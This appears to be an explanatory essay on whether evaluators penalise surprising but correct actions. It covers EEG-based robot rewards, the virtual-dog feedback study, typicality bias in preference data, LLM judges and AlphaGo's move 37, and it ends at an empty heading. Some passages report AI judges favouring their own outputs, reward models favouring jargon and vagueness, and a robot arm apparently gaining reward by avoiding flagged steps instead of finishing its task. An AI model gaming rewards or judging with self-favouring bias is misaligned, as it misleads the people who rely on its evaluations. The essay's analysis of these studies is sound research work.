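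The P3 is prominent in the head-turning data. Engineers usually define the error potential as the average recording after errors minus the average after correct actions, so they count everything in that difference as part of it. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues question whether every peak in the difference is related to errors. They suspect that engineers use this definition because the origin of the peaks doesn't matter for their applications. Ignoring the origin is reasonable only if the agent's unexpected actions are always errors.

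Across the studies in the 2026 review, average detection accuracy ranged from 54% to 87.2%. The lowest figure comes from only two participants, who supervised a robot as it chose targets for drilling. The complete system still reached the correct target 97.3% of the time, because the supervisors could also correct the robot with hand gestures. The highest figure comes from a study in which a robot learned what people's gestures meant.

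These accuracies are hard to interpret without knowing how common errors were. If 20% of trials contain errors, a decoder that never reports one is 80% accurate. Chavarriaga and colleagues found that decoders often recognise correct trials better than errors, and they think this is partly because the decoders train on so few errors. *Customizing skills for assistive robotic manipulators* (Batzianoulis, Iwane and colleagues, 2021) reports that its decoder was right 83% of the time when given the moment to examine, but only 70% of the time when it had to monitor a robot arm continuously.

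In *Brain Responses During Robot-Error Observation*, Welke, Behncke and colleagues (2017) avoided most of the imbalance by showing roughly equal numbers of successes and failures. In one experiment, people watched videos of a robot arm that either poured orange juice into a cup or spilled it on the table. The decoder could tell the two apart for most viewers, though often only slightly better than chance. The tasks differ too much across studies to be sure whether other decoders owe some of their accuracy to the rarity of errors. The videos contained no odd but successful pours, since the arm moved identically every time and only the amount of juice varied.

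### How often an alarm is right

Suppose a decoder detects 80% of errors (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 80% of correct actions (its specificity). This is a realistic level, since Chavarriaga and colleagues put typical accuracy at about 80%. How far a designer can trust its alarms depends on how often the agent makes mistakes:

| In 1,000 actions | A quarter are errors | One in twenty is an error |
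|---|---|---|
| Errors that raise an alarm | 200 of 250 | 40 of 50 |
| Correct actions that raise an alarm | 150 of 750 | 190 of 950 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 200/350 = 57% | 40/230 = 17% |

The first column resembles a calibration session and the second an agent that has nearly learned the task. The decoder is equally good in both, but correct actions are so common in the second that false alarms outnumber real ones. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (Xu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) reports a less accurate, real decoder, which correctly classified 73% of errors and 70% of correct actions in a maze game. At those rates, 45% of alarms would be right if 25% of actions were errors, and 11% if 5% were.

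For an emergency stop, that would mean eight needless stops for every useful one. False alarms do less harm in learning, because the agent can average over many attempts at the same action. If an alarm gives a reward of −1 and no alarm gives +1, the decoder in the table gives a correct action an average reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6 and an error an average of −0.6. Correct actions rank above errors however rare errors are, and more data makes the difference clearer. This is why Chavarriaga and colleagues expect learning to tolerate less accurate decoding than immediate correction does.

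Averaging doesn't help when a correct action surprises the observer. If the observer's brain responds as it would to an error, the decoder raises an alarm 80% of the time and the action earns −0.6 on average, the same as a real mistake. A perfect decoder would make this worse, because it would raise an alarm every time and the average would fall to −1. Better electrodes and classifiers reduce the random false alarms on correct actions shown in the table, but they would also make the agent avoid the surprising action more reliably for as long as it kept surprising the observer.

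Missed errors may become more common over a long session, because watching a robot practise for hours is likely to be boring. The 2026 review includes a study in which boredom weakened people's error potentials and another in which mental arithmetic did.

### Turning the output into a reward

Most of the reward rules that Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues list are simple. The most common rule gives −1 when the decoder detects an error and +1 when it doesn't. Others give 0 or −0.25 for an error. One early study tried to distinguish large errors (−1) from small ones (−0.5), but two later attempts to read severity from brain signals failed, even though the experimenters in one had told people exactly which errors to regard as large. The agent therefore usually receives the same penalty for slight and serious errors.

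All these rules treat a detected response as negative feedback. Much of the evidence on observers suggests that the response is unsigned. If so, the negative value is assigned by the engineer, not by the observer's brain.

The algorithm in *Maximizing BCI Human Feedback using Active Learning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2020) explicitly assumes that an observer first works out the policy they consider optimal, then judges each action by whether it agrees with that policy. Under this assumption, an action better than anything the observer had thought of counts as bad.

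Xu and colleagues make a similar assumption in mathematical form. They suppose that the observer has a policy π, which gives the probability of each action a in a situation s, and that the observer approves of an action with that probability. They connect the policy to a value Q for each action:

π(a|s) = exp[(Q(s, a) − V(s))/α]

Here V(s) is a single number for the whole situation, and α sets how sharply the observer distinguishes good actions from bad. Taking logarithms gives Q(s, a) = V(s) + α ln π(a|s). If the observer expects the agent to act as they would themselves, −ln π(a|s) is the surprise S of the action, so

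Q(s, a) = V(s) − αS(a)

In this model, an action's value falls in direct proportion to how much it surprises the observer. The agent's reward is derived from this value, Q, with an adjustment for the situation the action leads to. This works well when the observer knows the best move, as they probably do in a small maze. But if the agent found a better move than the one the observer expected, the same equations would penalise it.

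### Combining it with the task's own reward

In the earliest experiments, brain signals were the only feedback. In one, which both older reviews describe, people watched a cursor move left or right along a line, towards a target or away from it. An algorithm made an action less likely whenever the decoder signalled an error, and in an analysis of the recordings it learned the correct policy in about 50 trials. In a later experiment with 12 people, Iturrate and colleagues used a cursor, a simulated robot arm and a real one. Their decoder was about 73.5% accurate, and the devices reached about 12 targets per run, compared with about 2 for random movement.

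These studies were important because they showed that an agent can learn from such a noisy signal. But they provide little evidence about correct actions that surprise the evaluator, because the tasks allowed almost none. When the agent moves along a line, the only correct move is towards the target, and everyone watching can see which way that is.

Larger tasks need far more feedback than one person can give, so later researchers used the brain signal to guide an agent early in training and then relied on the task's own reward. Akinola and colleagues gave their robot 100 points for reaching the goal, −100 for hitting an obstacle and −1 for every other step. A robot that moves at random hardly ever reaches the goal and learns very little from this reward, so they used the brain signal to train a separate policy to predict which actions the observer would approve of. This policy controlled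 the robot in about 80% of episodes at first, falling steadily to zero by the middle of training. It helped with five of the seven observers, whose decoders were between 60% and 67% accurate. The other two decoders, at 56% and 57%, were too inaccurate to be useful.

Xu and colleagues added the brain-based reward to the game score and reduced its weight as training went on. The weight was 3e^(−n/80) after n episodes, so it fell from 3 at the start to 1.1 after 80 episodes and about 0.02 after 400. They also collected all the feedback in advance, by showing people 10 or 20 example games. The agent learned about 2.25 times faster than without feedback and needed about three-quarters fewer reactions than an agent that used the observer's feedback at every step. But the observers never saw the agent's own play, so if it found a new route, the reward model had to estimate their reaction from the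 examples.

Fading offers some protection against surprise as well as noise. Once the weight is close to zero, the agent can keep any strategy that earns points, whatever an observer would think of it. But if early feedback steers the agent towards the familiar route and that route works well enough, it may have little reason to try another.

Wang and colleagues let the policy trained on brain signals control a simulated robot arm for only the first 20% of training. After that, the arm imitated earlier actions only if they had earned more reward than currently predicted. To try to remove wrong labels, the algorithm also keeps a second store of "purified" feedback, containing only labels that the model already predicts with confidence. When they simulated feedback that was right 60% of the time, 80% of the labels in this store were right.

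The filter works because random labelling errors are inconsistent. If an observer reacts badly to the same unfamiliar movement every time, the labels are consistent, so the model would learn to predict them and the store would fill up with them. If the observer later began to react well to the movement, the filter might reject the first few favourable labels as noise.

### The robot arm

Kim and colleagues tested how much weight a brain-based reward should have. Their simulated seven-joint arm had to reach an object on a cluttered table and carry it to a goal area. They added the weighted brain-based reward described earlier to the task's own reward, which covered only successes and collisions. The weight apparently stayed the same for all 250,000 training steps, without the fading used in the earlier studies.

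| Weight of the brain-based reward | Success rate (± spread) | Path efficiency | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 ± 0.38 | 0.64 | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 ± 0.43 | 0.65 | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 ± 0.43 | 0.71 | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 ± 0.45 | 0.69 | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 ± 0.42 | 0.77 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 ± 0.32 | 0.73 | 1.86 |

Success rose from 0.22 to 0.37 as the weight increased to 0.3, then fell to 0.14 at 0.5. The spreads are large, and if they are standard deviations, the spread of 0.45 around the 0.37 average is close to the maximum possible, about 0.48, so most of the individual results were close to complete success or complete failure. It would then take about 62 independent results at each setting for the gap between 0.22 and 0.37 to reach twice its standard error. Kim and colleagues don't say how many results each average includes.

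A second test gives better evidence that the reward helped. They fixed the weight at 0.3 and trained the arm with each of twelve people's decoders, five times per decoder. In nearly every case, it learned faster than the arm without brain signals. The claim that small and moderate weights reduced collisions is weaker, since there were more collisions at 0.1 and 0.2 than with no brain signal.

Kim and colleagues think the decline at high weights probably came from amplified noise, which pushed the arm towards cautious corrections instead of progress. The low number of collisions at a weight of 0.5 fits this explanation, although its spread was 15.17. The reward formula could also explain the decline. If the decoder puts the chance of an error at 0.2 and the weight is 0.5, the arm gets 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.15 per step, or 15 over a hundred such steps, whether or not it moves closer to the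 object. At a high weight, the arm may therefore have earned more reward by avoiding steps the decoder would flag as errors than by finishing the task.

A penalty on unexpected movements could also make an arm timid, but this study can't show whether surprise caused the decline. Nobody watched the arm, so its movements can't have surprised anyone. The brain recordings came from a public dataset of twelve people watching robot actions, apparently the head-turning experiment. Kim and colleagues explain that the recordings passed through the decoder in sequence, but not how they matched a recording to each movement of the arm. The results show what happens when an agent receives more or less of a noisy reward, and they would look much the same if the original observers had reacted only to errors.

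### The missing test

The obvious experiment would record people's brain signals as they watch an agent learn, and measure the response to correct but unexpected actions separately. Neither the 2022 review nor the 2026 one describes such an experiment, and none of the individual studies above did it, though one may exist elsewhere. Some existing recordings probably include such actions, such as when a robot that has failed repeatedly first gets a gesture right, but to find them researchers would need to know what the observer expected.

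The nearest case in the 2026 review concerns singularities, positions in which a robot arm can no longer move freely in every direction. People guided an arm by hand while its controller steered it away from these positions. The controller worked as intended, but its movements still produced detectable error potentials, which the researchers linked to a lack of predictability. People preferred the more predictable steering strategy, which also produced weaker signals. No agent learned from the signals, so the study shows only that a useful movement can trigger error potentials.

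A second example of a near miss involves a robot arm that passed close to a wine glass. In the main experiments of Batzianoulis and colleagues, people held a joystick and let go of it when they thought the arm was about to do something wrong. In a control condition, an operator held the joystick and never let go, while the participants only watched and judged each pass afterward. On average they judged about 31 passes to be wrong, but the arm hit the glass only about 6 times, so at least 25 of those passes were safe. The average brain response to all the passes judged to be wrong, most of them safe, closely resembled the one from people who used the joystick (r = 0.87).

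For Batzianoulis and colleagues this was a success, because they wanted the arm to move in a way its user was comfortable with. They weighted each movement by 1 minus the decoded probability of an error and used the weighted movements to infer the path the person preferred. In their first experiment, people corrected 60 of 224 movements before this training and 9 of 336 after it. A person who lives with a robot arm may well want it to keep its distance from the glassware, in which case the observer's expectation is part of the task. If the aim had been the shortest path that didn't touch the glass, the same training would have taught the arm to avoid passes that were fine.

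## Testing whether ratings and preferences follow expectation

A person who rates an agent's action or chooses between two outputs has time to think. Even if the action startles them, they can work out that it was good and reward it. The unsigned responses in some of the brain recordings therefore need not carry over to ratings and choices, which researchers have to test separately.

### The virtual dog

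In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, people recruited online trained a virtual dog to cross a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. The researchers told each person that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed them examples of all three. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest safe route. After every step, the person moved a slider on a scale from −50 to 50. Its labels ran from a mild electric shock and scolding to praise and treats, with "do nothing" at zero.

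Each person watched three runs. The dog behaved as described in the first two, and every dog took the detour in the third, so the researchers could compare ratings of the same first step. People rated that step 9.8 on average if their dog had been walking through the green squares, −18.3 if it had already been taking the detour, and −10.8 if it had been taking the shortest route. The 9.8 average differed reliably from the other two, but the difference between −18.3 and −10.8 could easily be due to chance.

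If people had been penalising surprise, the mildest feedback should have gone to the dog that took the detour for the third time in a row, because nothing about that step was unexpected. Instead that dog received the harshest average rating. At least half of the people with a bad dog gave the unexpected detour a score of 24 or more. (The average was only 9.8 because some of the others rated it harshly.)

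### Feedback as a comparison with past behaviour

The researchers model this kind of feedback with the advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and follows its usual policy afterwards. V(s) is the total it can expect if it follows its usual policy from the start. To see what this predicts for the dogs, suppose that walking through the green squares is worth 0, the detour 6 and the shortest safe route 10. (These values are invented.)

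| The dog's earlier route | Was the detour expected? | Advantage of the detour | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the green squares | No | 6 − 0 = +6 | +9.8 |
| The detour | Yes | 6 − 6 = 0 | −18.3 |
| The shortest safe route | No | 6 − 10 = −4 | −10.8 |

The advantage function is a signed prediction error that uses the agent's usual behaviour as the expectation. It correctly predicts the sign of the average rating for the two dogs that changed their route. For the dog that kept taking the detour, it predicts a rating near zero, but people punished that dog. Perhaps they were comparing its route with the shortest one, which they had been told to teach. They may also have been annoyed that punishment had no effect, since the dogs' movements were programmed in advance. A simple rule that fits all three averages is to praise improvement and punish anything else that falls short of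 the best route.

The experiment is good evidence that people do not penalise surprise itself, at least when they can see whether a change is for the better. But nobody asked the participants what they expected, and someone who had just scolded a dog for two runs may have expected it to improve. More importantly, the detour was an error in all three conditions, because a shorter safe route was available. People who praised it were praising a smaller mistake than the previous one. No dog found a route better than any its trainer had thought of, so the experiment did not test how people respond to behaviour that is both surprising and correct.

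### COACH and TAMER

If people give feedback relative to past behaviour, the training algorithm should take this into account. The researchers designed one that does, called Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH). After each piece of feedback f, it changes the policy's parameters θ by

Δθ = η · f · ∇π(a|s) / π(a|s)

Here η is the learning rate and ∇π(a|s) is the direction of change that makes the action more probable. Dividing by the action's current probability corrects for common actions receiving feedback more often. Positive feedback always makes an action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and zero feedback leaves the policy unchanged. The researchers show that if the feedback equals the advantage on average, the policy improves until no small change would make it better.

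People can't see an agent's probabilities, so they have to estimate its usual behaviour by watching it. That estimate can be out of date. A trainer who hasn't noticed that a bad dog now usually takes the shortest route would praise the detour as an improvement, even though its real advantage is −4.

Knox and Stone's earlier method, TAMER, treats each piece of feedback as a sample of a fixed score for that action in that situation. It learns to predict these scores and picks the action with the highest prediction. This assumes that people would rate the same action equally whatever the agent had done before, which the virtual dog experiment shows is false. The assumption also causes trouble as the agent improves. Suppose a good action is worth 10 and the only alternative is worth 0. The advantage of the good action is 9 when the agent chooses it 10% of the time, but only 1 when the agent chooses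 it 90% of the time, so praise based on advantage shrinks as the agent chooses the action more often. COACH still reinforces the action when the rating falls to 1, whereas TAMER lowers its predicted score, as if the action had never been very good.

The researchers produced this failure on a real TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. They used many quick rewards to teach it to stay still when it saw a pink ball, and then taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still. They gave it one small reward for this, and it moved forward. The single reward was much smaller than the earlier total, so TAMER lowered its score for staying until moving forward had the higher score.

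With COACH, the robot learned all five target behaviours, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, it learned the three simple ones but not the two that combined several skills. The trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately used the fading praise that suits COACH, so this is more a demonstration than a fair comparison. Still, it shows that expectations can distort training even when the evaluator doesn't mind surprises. An evaluator who saves praise for unexpected improvements gives less and less to good behaviour they have come to expect, and an algorithm that treats each rating as a measure of how good the behaviour is may then unlearn it.

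### Measuring how predictable a text is

An evaluator who compares two written answers usually knows nothing about how the writer performed before. Their expectations come from everything else they have read, which no researcher can record. Researchers use a language model as a stand-in. The model reads the text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to each token before seeing it. The average surprise of a text with n tokens is

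−(1/n) · [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ]

where p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first token, and so on. If a three-token text has probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the surprises are 0.69, 1.61 and 0.11, and the average is 0.80. The unit is the nat, after the natural logarithm. Many papers report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the average surprise, or about 2.2 in this example. A perplexity of 2.2 means that the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens each time.

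Average surprise per token can be misleadingly high for short texts. The first few tokens are always surprising because the model has no information about the topic yet, and a short text has few later tokens to bring the average down. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* gives the example of a model-written story that consisted only of the word "Silence" and scored 6.2 nats per token. The remedy is to give the model the writing prompt first and count only the surprise of the story itself.

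Even a careful score measures how probable a text is under a language model, which may differ from what a particular reader expected. The score also mixes surprise with novelty. A stock phrase gets a high probability partly because it is common everywhere and partly because the preceding words make it likely, and the averaged score does not separate the two effects.

### Typicality bias in human preferences

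Several findings in psychology suggest that people like predictable text. People tend to grow fonder of things they have encountered before, and to judge a statement as more truthful when it is easy to read. They are less critical of information that fits what they already believe. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Verbalized Sampling* that these tendencies cause a typicality bias in the data used to train language models, and they tried to measure it.

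They needed to compare answers that were equally good but not equally predictable. For this they used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which annotators gave each answer one rating for correctness and another for overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and scored every answer's predictability with two large base models (language models that have learned to continue text but have had no training on instructions or preferences). Then they fitted the usual preference formula to see whether the more predictable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating:

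probability that A beats B = 1/(1 + e^(−α·d))

Here d is how much less surprising A is than B, in nats per token, and α measures the strength of the bias. If predictability made no difference, α would be zero. The estimates were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An α of 0.57 means that an answer less surprising by 1 nat per token should win 64% of the time. Few pairs differ by that much. At a more typical difference of about 0.6 nats per token, the more predictable answer should win about 59% of the time.

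Zhang and colleagues also analysed all 28,283 pairs, adding the difference in correctness to the formula as a second factor, and got slightly lower values of 0.46 to 0.49. So the result does not depend on using only the tied pairs.

In their theoretical model, Zhang and colleagues add α times the log-probability of the whole answer to its reward, but they estimated α from the average log-probability per token. Reusing their estimates in that model can therefore greatly exaggerate the effect. If two 200-token answers differ by 0.1 nats per token, the more predictable one has a 51% chance of winning when α is applied to the averages. It would be almost certain to win if the same α were applied to the whole answers, which differ by 20 nats.

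The correctness ratings are this study's best feature and also its main weakness, because they came from the same kind of annotators whose bias the study was meant to measure. An annotator who distrusts an unfamiliar but correct answer may also rate it as less correct. The matching would then pair it with an answer that really is flawed, and the estimate would miss some of the bias. In other pairs the bias may be smaller than it looks, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, completeness or relevance. If the clearer answer is also more predictable, annotators will prefer it for good reasons, but their preference will still raise α.

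Zhang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in four more preference datasets, using 2,500 pairs from each and five smaller base models. The preferred answer was the more predictable one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, depending on the dataset and the model. Most of these datasets have no separate correctness ratings, so the preferred answers may simply have been better. In one of them, the preferences came from GPT-4 instead of people. I therefore put most weight on the HelpSteer result, which shows that people favour predictable answers among those they consider equally correct.

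### Judge models and familiar text

Developers increasingly use language models instead of people as judges. The measure fits these models better than it fits people, because a model's own probabilities can serve as its expectations. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) ran an early test in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They suspected that some judge models favour their own answers because the models favour text they can easily predict.

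They used a public collection of 33,000 conversations in which people had voted for one of two models' answers. They sorted the pairs by the difference in perplexity and compared how often the judge and the human voters chose the same answer. Comparing with people is useful because predictable answers may be better on average, in which case a fair judge should favour them somewhat. Most of the judges favoured them more strongly than people did, whether or not they had written the answer themselves. A model can usually predict its own writing easily, so a preference for predictable text would look like a preference for its own work.

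The judges were mostly small models from 2023. GPT-4 had the strongest self-preference. It agreed with human voters 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. OpenAI did not provide the probabilities needed for the perplexity test, so Wataoka and colleagues could not check whether familiarity was the reason.

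Newer studies suggest that familiarity explains only part of such biases. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) gave judges a checklist of yes-or-no questions with verifiable answers, such as whether a program passes a test. They divided how often a judge wrongly passed its own failed work by how often it wrongly passed the failed work of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

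If familiarity explained everything, the ratio should fall to about 1 among outputs the judge finds equally predictable. For the most predictable quarter of outputs, it was 1.48 on programming problems and 1.03 on medical conversations, both reliably above 1. On a third benchmark, which tests simple instruction-following, it was 0.94, and chance could explain the difference from 1. The ratios for less predictable outputs were too noisy to interpret. Whether the judge recognised its own work seemed to matter more. On the programming problems, the ratio was 1.88 when the judge identified the output as its own and 0.72 when it did not.

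This test is imperfect because a judge's own outputs could still be the most predictable ones within that quarter. Pombal and colleagues also measured only how readily judges excuse wrong answers, which provides little evidence about whether they reject correct answers that look strange.

*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by having a judge model compare answers in different languages. The judge's preference correlated with the difference in perplexity at only −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge was still more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one.

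### Following two model families through training

If human preferences contain a typicality bias, a model trained on them might learn to write predictably and, when used as a judge, to reward predictable writing. Using such a judge to train the next model could make the problem worse with every generation. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* tested this in September 2026 with two open model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers had released a copy of the model after each stage of training. In both families, the base model learned first to imitate example answers and then from pairs of answers ranked by preference. OLMo-2 was then trained on tasks with checkable answers.

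The researchers had every version write 20 short stories for each of ten prompts, then scored each story with the other family's base model. Stories from the trained versions were less surprising per token than those from their own base model, by 7% to 9% for OLMo-2 and 24% to 25% for Zephyr. Zephyr's average fell from 2.1 nats per token to 1.6, or from a perplexity of about 8 to about 5.

Nearly all of this drop occurred while the models were learning to imitate examples. Later training on preferences made the stories slightly less predictable to the outside model, although they were still more predictable to each family's own final model. This is evidence against attributing the whole change to biased preferences. Such preferences could still make a model's outputs less varied, because stories can become more alike without becoming easier to predict on average.

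Each version also judged 200 pairs of stories written by the other model family. The researchers showed it both stories and recorded the probability that it would pick each one as "better", then swapped the order and averaged the results. They then estimated how this probability changed with the difference in the stories' average surprise, holding the difference in length fixed. OLMo-2's base model slightly preferred the more predictable story, by about 2 percentage points on an average pair, and its final version preferred it by almost the same amount. Zephyr's judges, if anything, leaned slightly towards the less predictable story.

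With only ten prompts, the study could have missed a small change, so the researchers calculated the largest shift towards predictable stories that their data could not rule out. It was 2.7 points on an average pair and about 5 points on pairs with a very large difference in predictability. These limits apply only to what training added, and a judge could have preferred predictable text from the start. Under the "better" question, only OLMo-2's base model showed a reliable preference for predictable stories, which fits a suggestion by Wataoka and colleagues that judges may acquire this preference when they first learn to predict text.

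The wording of the question had a much larger effect. The researchers checked that each judge could tell a story from a copy with its words in random order. Asked which was "better", every judge chose the real story at least 88% of the time. Asked which was "more creative", the base models still did well, but all the trained versions failed. One Zephyr version chose the scrambled words 87% of the time, perhaps because it treated "creative" as "unusual". This bias is the opposite of a penalty on surprise, and it would be just as harmful in training because it rewards unexpected text whether or not it makes sense.

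### The trouble with making good text unpredictable

Every pair in that study set a story from one stage of training against a story from another. Later stories were more predictable and may also have been better or worse in other ways, so a judge that reacted to the stage of training could seem to be reacting to predictability. To fix this, the researchers tried to make pairs of stories from a single model that were equally good but differed in predictability. They tried three methods:

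| Method | Change in surprise (nats per token) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model for an improbable story | −0.03 | The stories were no less predictable |
| Make the model choose unlikely words more often | +0.77 | Coherence scores of 2, 3, 4 and 4 out of 5, against 5 for all four ordinary stories |
| Pick the less predictable of its ordinary stories | +0.18 | Coherence scores of 1, 2, 4 and 4.5, against 2, 3, 3.5 and 4 for their partners |

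The researchers scored the stories themselves without knowing which was which. Three of the eight less predictable stories scored 2 or lower. In one of these, a river on a map "hasn't existed for centuries" and then turns out to have been erased. The researchers preferred the more predictable story in six of the eight pairs, so a judge that did the same would often have been right.

Eight pairs are too few to say how often unpredictable writing is bad, and a stronger model or a skilled human writer might have done better. But the attempt shows why it is hard to find a typicality bias that is clearly a mistake. These researchers were trying to produce correct surprises, one of the four kinds of action in the table, and kept producing unexpected errors instead. Studies that only analyse existing text have the same difficulty, since some answers will be unpredictable because they are muddled.

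### Other habits that resemble a taste for the familiar

A preference for a common feature of text, such as lists, can also look like a preference for predictability. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the data used to train several reward models. When only one answer in a pair was structured, with a list for instance, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. If lists were also easier to predict than prose, by 0.6 nats per token (an invented figure), fitting the preference formula to pairs that differ only in this way would give an α of ln(65.5/34.5)/0.6, or about 1.07. That is well above the estimate from HelpSteer, but it would come entirely from annotators' preference for lists.

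To isolate such habits, the researchers had a language model rewrite answers so that they differed mainly in one feature, such as length or the amount of jargon. Both versions were rewritten so that traces of the process would not distinguish them. Reward models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time and the wordier one 60.1% of the time. People chose the more structured version almost as often, so the models agreed with the human majority on most of those pairs. The models disagreed with the majority on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness, because they chose the version with more jargon or the vaguer one much more often than people did.

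The results for jargon are hard to explain by a preference for familiar language alone. In one rewritten answer, exercise "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis", which few readers would find easier than saying that it helps keep blood pressure healthy. Reward models may have learned to associate technical language with good answers, since annotators had chosen the answer with more jargon 54.4% of the time. The researchers did not measure how predictable the rewritten answers were, so this evidence is only suggestive.

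Length can also be confused with predictability. Longer texts can have lower average surprise because the difficult opening makes up less of the total, so a study that measures predictability but ignores length may attribute an effect of length to predictability. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, training made judges in both families more inclined to call the longer story more creative. When asked which story was better, Zephyr's judges increasingly chose the longer one and OLMo-2's the shorter one. Pombal and colleagues found that the self-preference ratio on programming problems rose from 0.90 for the shortest quarter of the judges' own outputs to 5.32 for the longest. The main formula that Zhang and colleagues fitted to HelpSteer has no term for length or format, so their α could include some of the effect of both.

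Presentation order also affects ratings. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), 94 people compared answers as either text or audio, and in both cases they rated the second answer slightly higher. Familiarity could explain this, since they had already read or heard one answer to the same question, but so could a simple bias towards whatever came last. People also expressed stronger preferences when comparing text. When they picked a winner, their ratings of the two answers differed by an average of 42 points out of 100 for text and 28 for audio.

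### Ratings that change when the content does not

All these studies assume that an evaluator would give roughly the same rating to the same thing twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, checked this in two public datasets of human ratings. In one of them, an annotator rated the same exchange on three occasions, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The user had said hello, and the model had said hello back and offered to help. The annotator probably had no real opinion about the greeting but had to enter a number anyway. Growing familiarity could also explain the ratings if they came in that order, but this is less likely.

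That example is extreme. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the same person's ratings of identical content differed by at least 15 points, and by 35 on average, but they selected these cases for their inconsistency. A fairer figure comes from all 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same person, 20% of which had ratings at least 15 points apart.

Changes in wording also had large effects. In the second dataset, people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of pairs. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version. This could happen if a reader was used to the technical terms in only one version, or if they skimmed one of the requests.

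Unstable ratings can distort the estimate of typicality bias in either direction. Random errors in the helpfulness ratings would blur the relationship with predictability and make α look smaller than it is. Random errors in the correctness ratings could make α look larger, because two answers with the same rating may not be equally correct if one was rated generously and the other harshly. If predictable answers are more often correct, the more predictable answer in a pair matched on correctness ratings will also tend to be the more correct one. Annotators who preferred it would sometimes be rewarding its correctness, but that would count as typicality bias in the formula.

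## Learning from expert reactions to unfamiliar game moves

It is hard to prove that annotators were wrong to prefer a predictable story, because there is no outside test of a story's quality. Judgments of board game moves are easier to check, because every game has a result and the best programs now play so much better than people that researchers can use them to evaluate single moves. This makes games a good place to look for experts who misjudged a move because they did not expect it. The best-known case involves AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind.

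### Move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board. In the second game, AlphaGo played black. On move 37, it turned away from a group of stones in the lower half of the board and played in a mostly open area on the right, diagonally below a lone white stone.

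Players call this a shoulder hit. It usually pushes the opponent towards the edge, where they gain territory, and gives the attacker influence over the centre. Most players thought this was a fair trade when the opponent's stone was on the third line from the edge. But Lee's stone was on the fourth line, which put AlphaGo's on the fifth, and by convention that gave Lee too much territory. The web page *Move 37* describes fifth-line stones as too high to fight for territory and too low to build influence. But the convention had exceptions. In emeraldemon's forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, one player pointed out that the professional Takemiya had given opponents fourth-line territory by playing on the sixth line.

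Google put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. That is a surprise of −ln(0.0001), or 9.21, twice the surprise of an action with a probability of 1 in 100. About 325 points on the board were empty, so a person who placed the stone at random would have been about 30 times more likely to choose that point. Google did not explain the figure, but it probably came from the part of AlphaGo that predicts human moves. If so, it measures how unlikely the move was for a human player, and the commentators may have found the move less improbable from AlphaGo, which they had already watched for a whole game.

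Later retellings muddle what those commentators said. The two on the English broadcast were Michael Redmond, a 9-dan professional (the highest rank), and Chris Garlock, a 3-dan player and the managing editor of a Go journal. Reporters in Seoul quoted one commentator as calling the move "very surprising" (or "very strange", in another report) and the other as saying, "I thought it was a mistake." The reports name neither, but they describe the first as an enormously talented player, which fits Redmond better. *Move 37* attributes the "mistake" line to Redmond. It also puts the stone at K10, the exact centre of the board, whereas players in the forum thread that day put it at P10. If Garlock said the "mistake" line, the stronger player only called the move surprising, and the weaker player thought it was an error.

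Fan Hui, the European champion, had lost five games to AlphaGo the previous October and had since advised the DeepMind team. He too found the move odd at first. After about ten seconds he saw how it worked with the 18 black stones already on the board. He called it beautiful and told a reporter, "It's not a human move. I've never seen a human play this move." Months of playing against AlphaGo had probably changed what he expected from it, and he was not a neutral judge because he advised the team that built it.

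*AlphaGo Don't Care* (2016), which Anders Kierulf wrote on the day of the game, describes one of those connections. At move 15, AlphaGo made an intrusion that professionals usually leave until much later. It added a stone at move 29, and the shoulder hit then made the combination work, leaving Black with ten points of territory there. An evaluator who scored each move as it came could have marked down both the intrusion and the shoulder hit, even though the intrusion helped make the shoulder hit good.

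### "A mistake" and "I can't tell"

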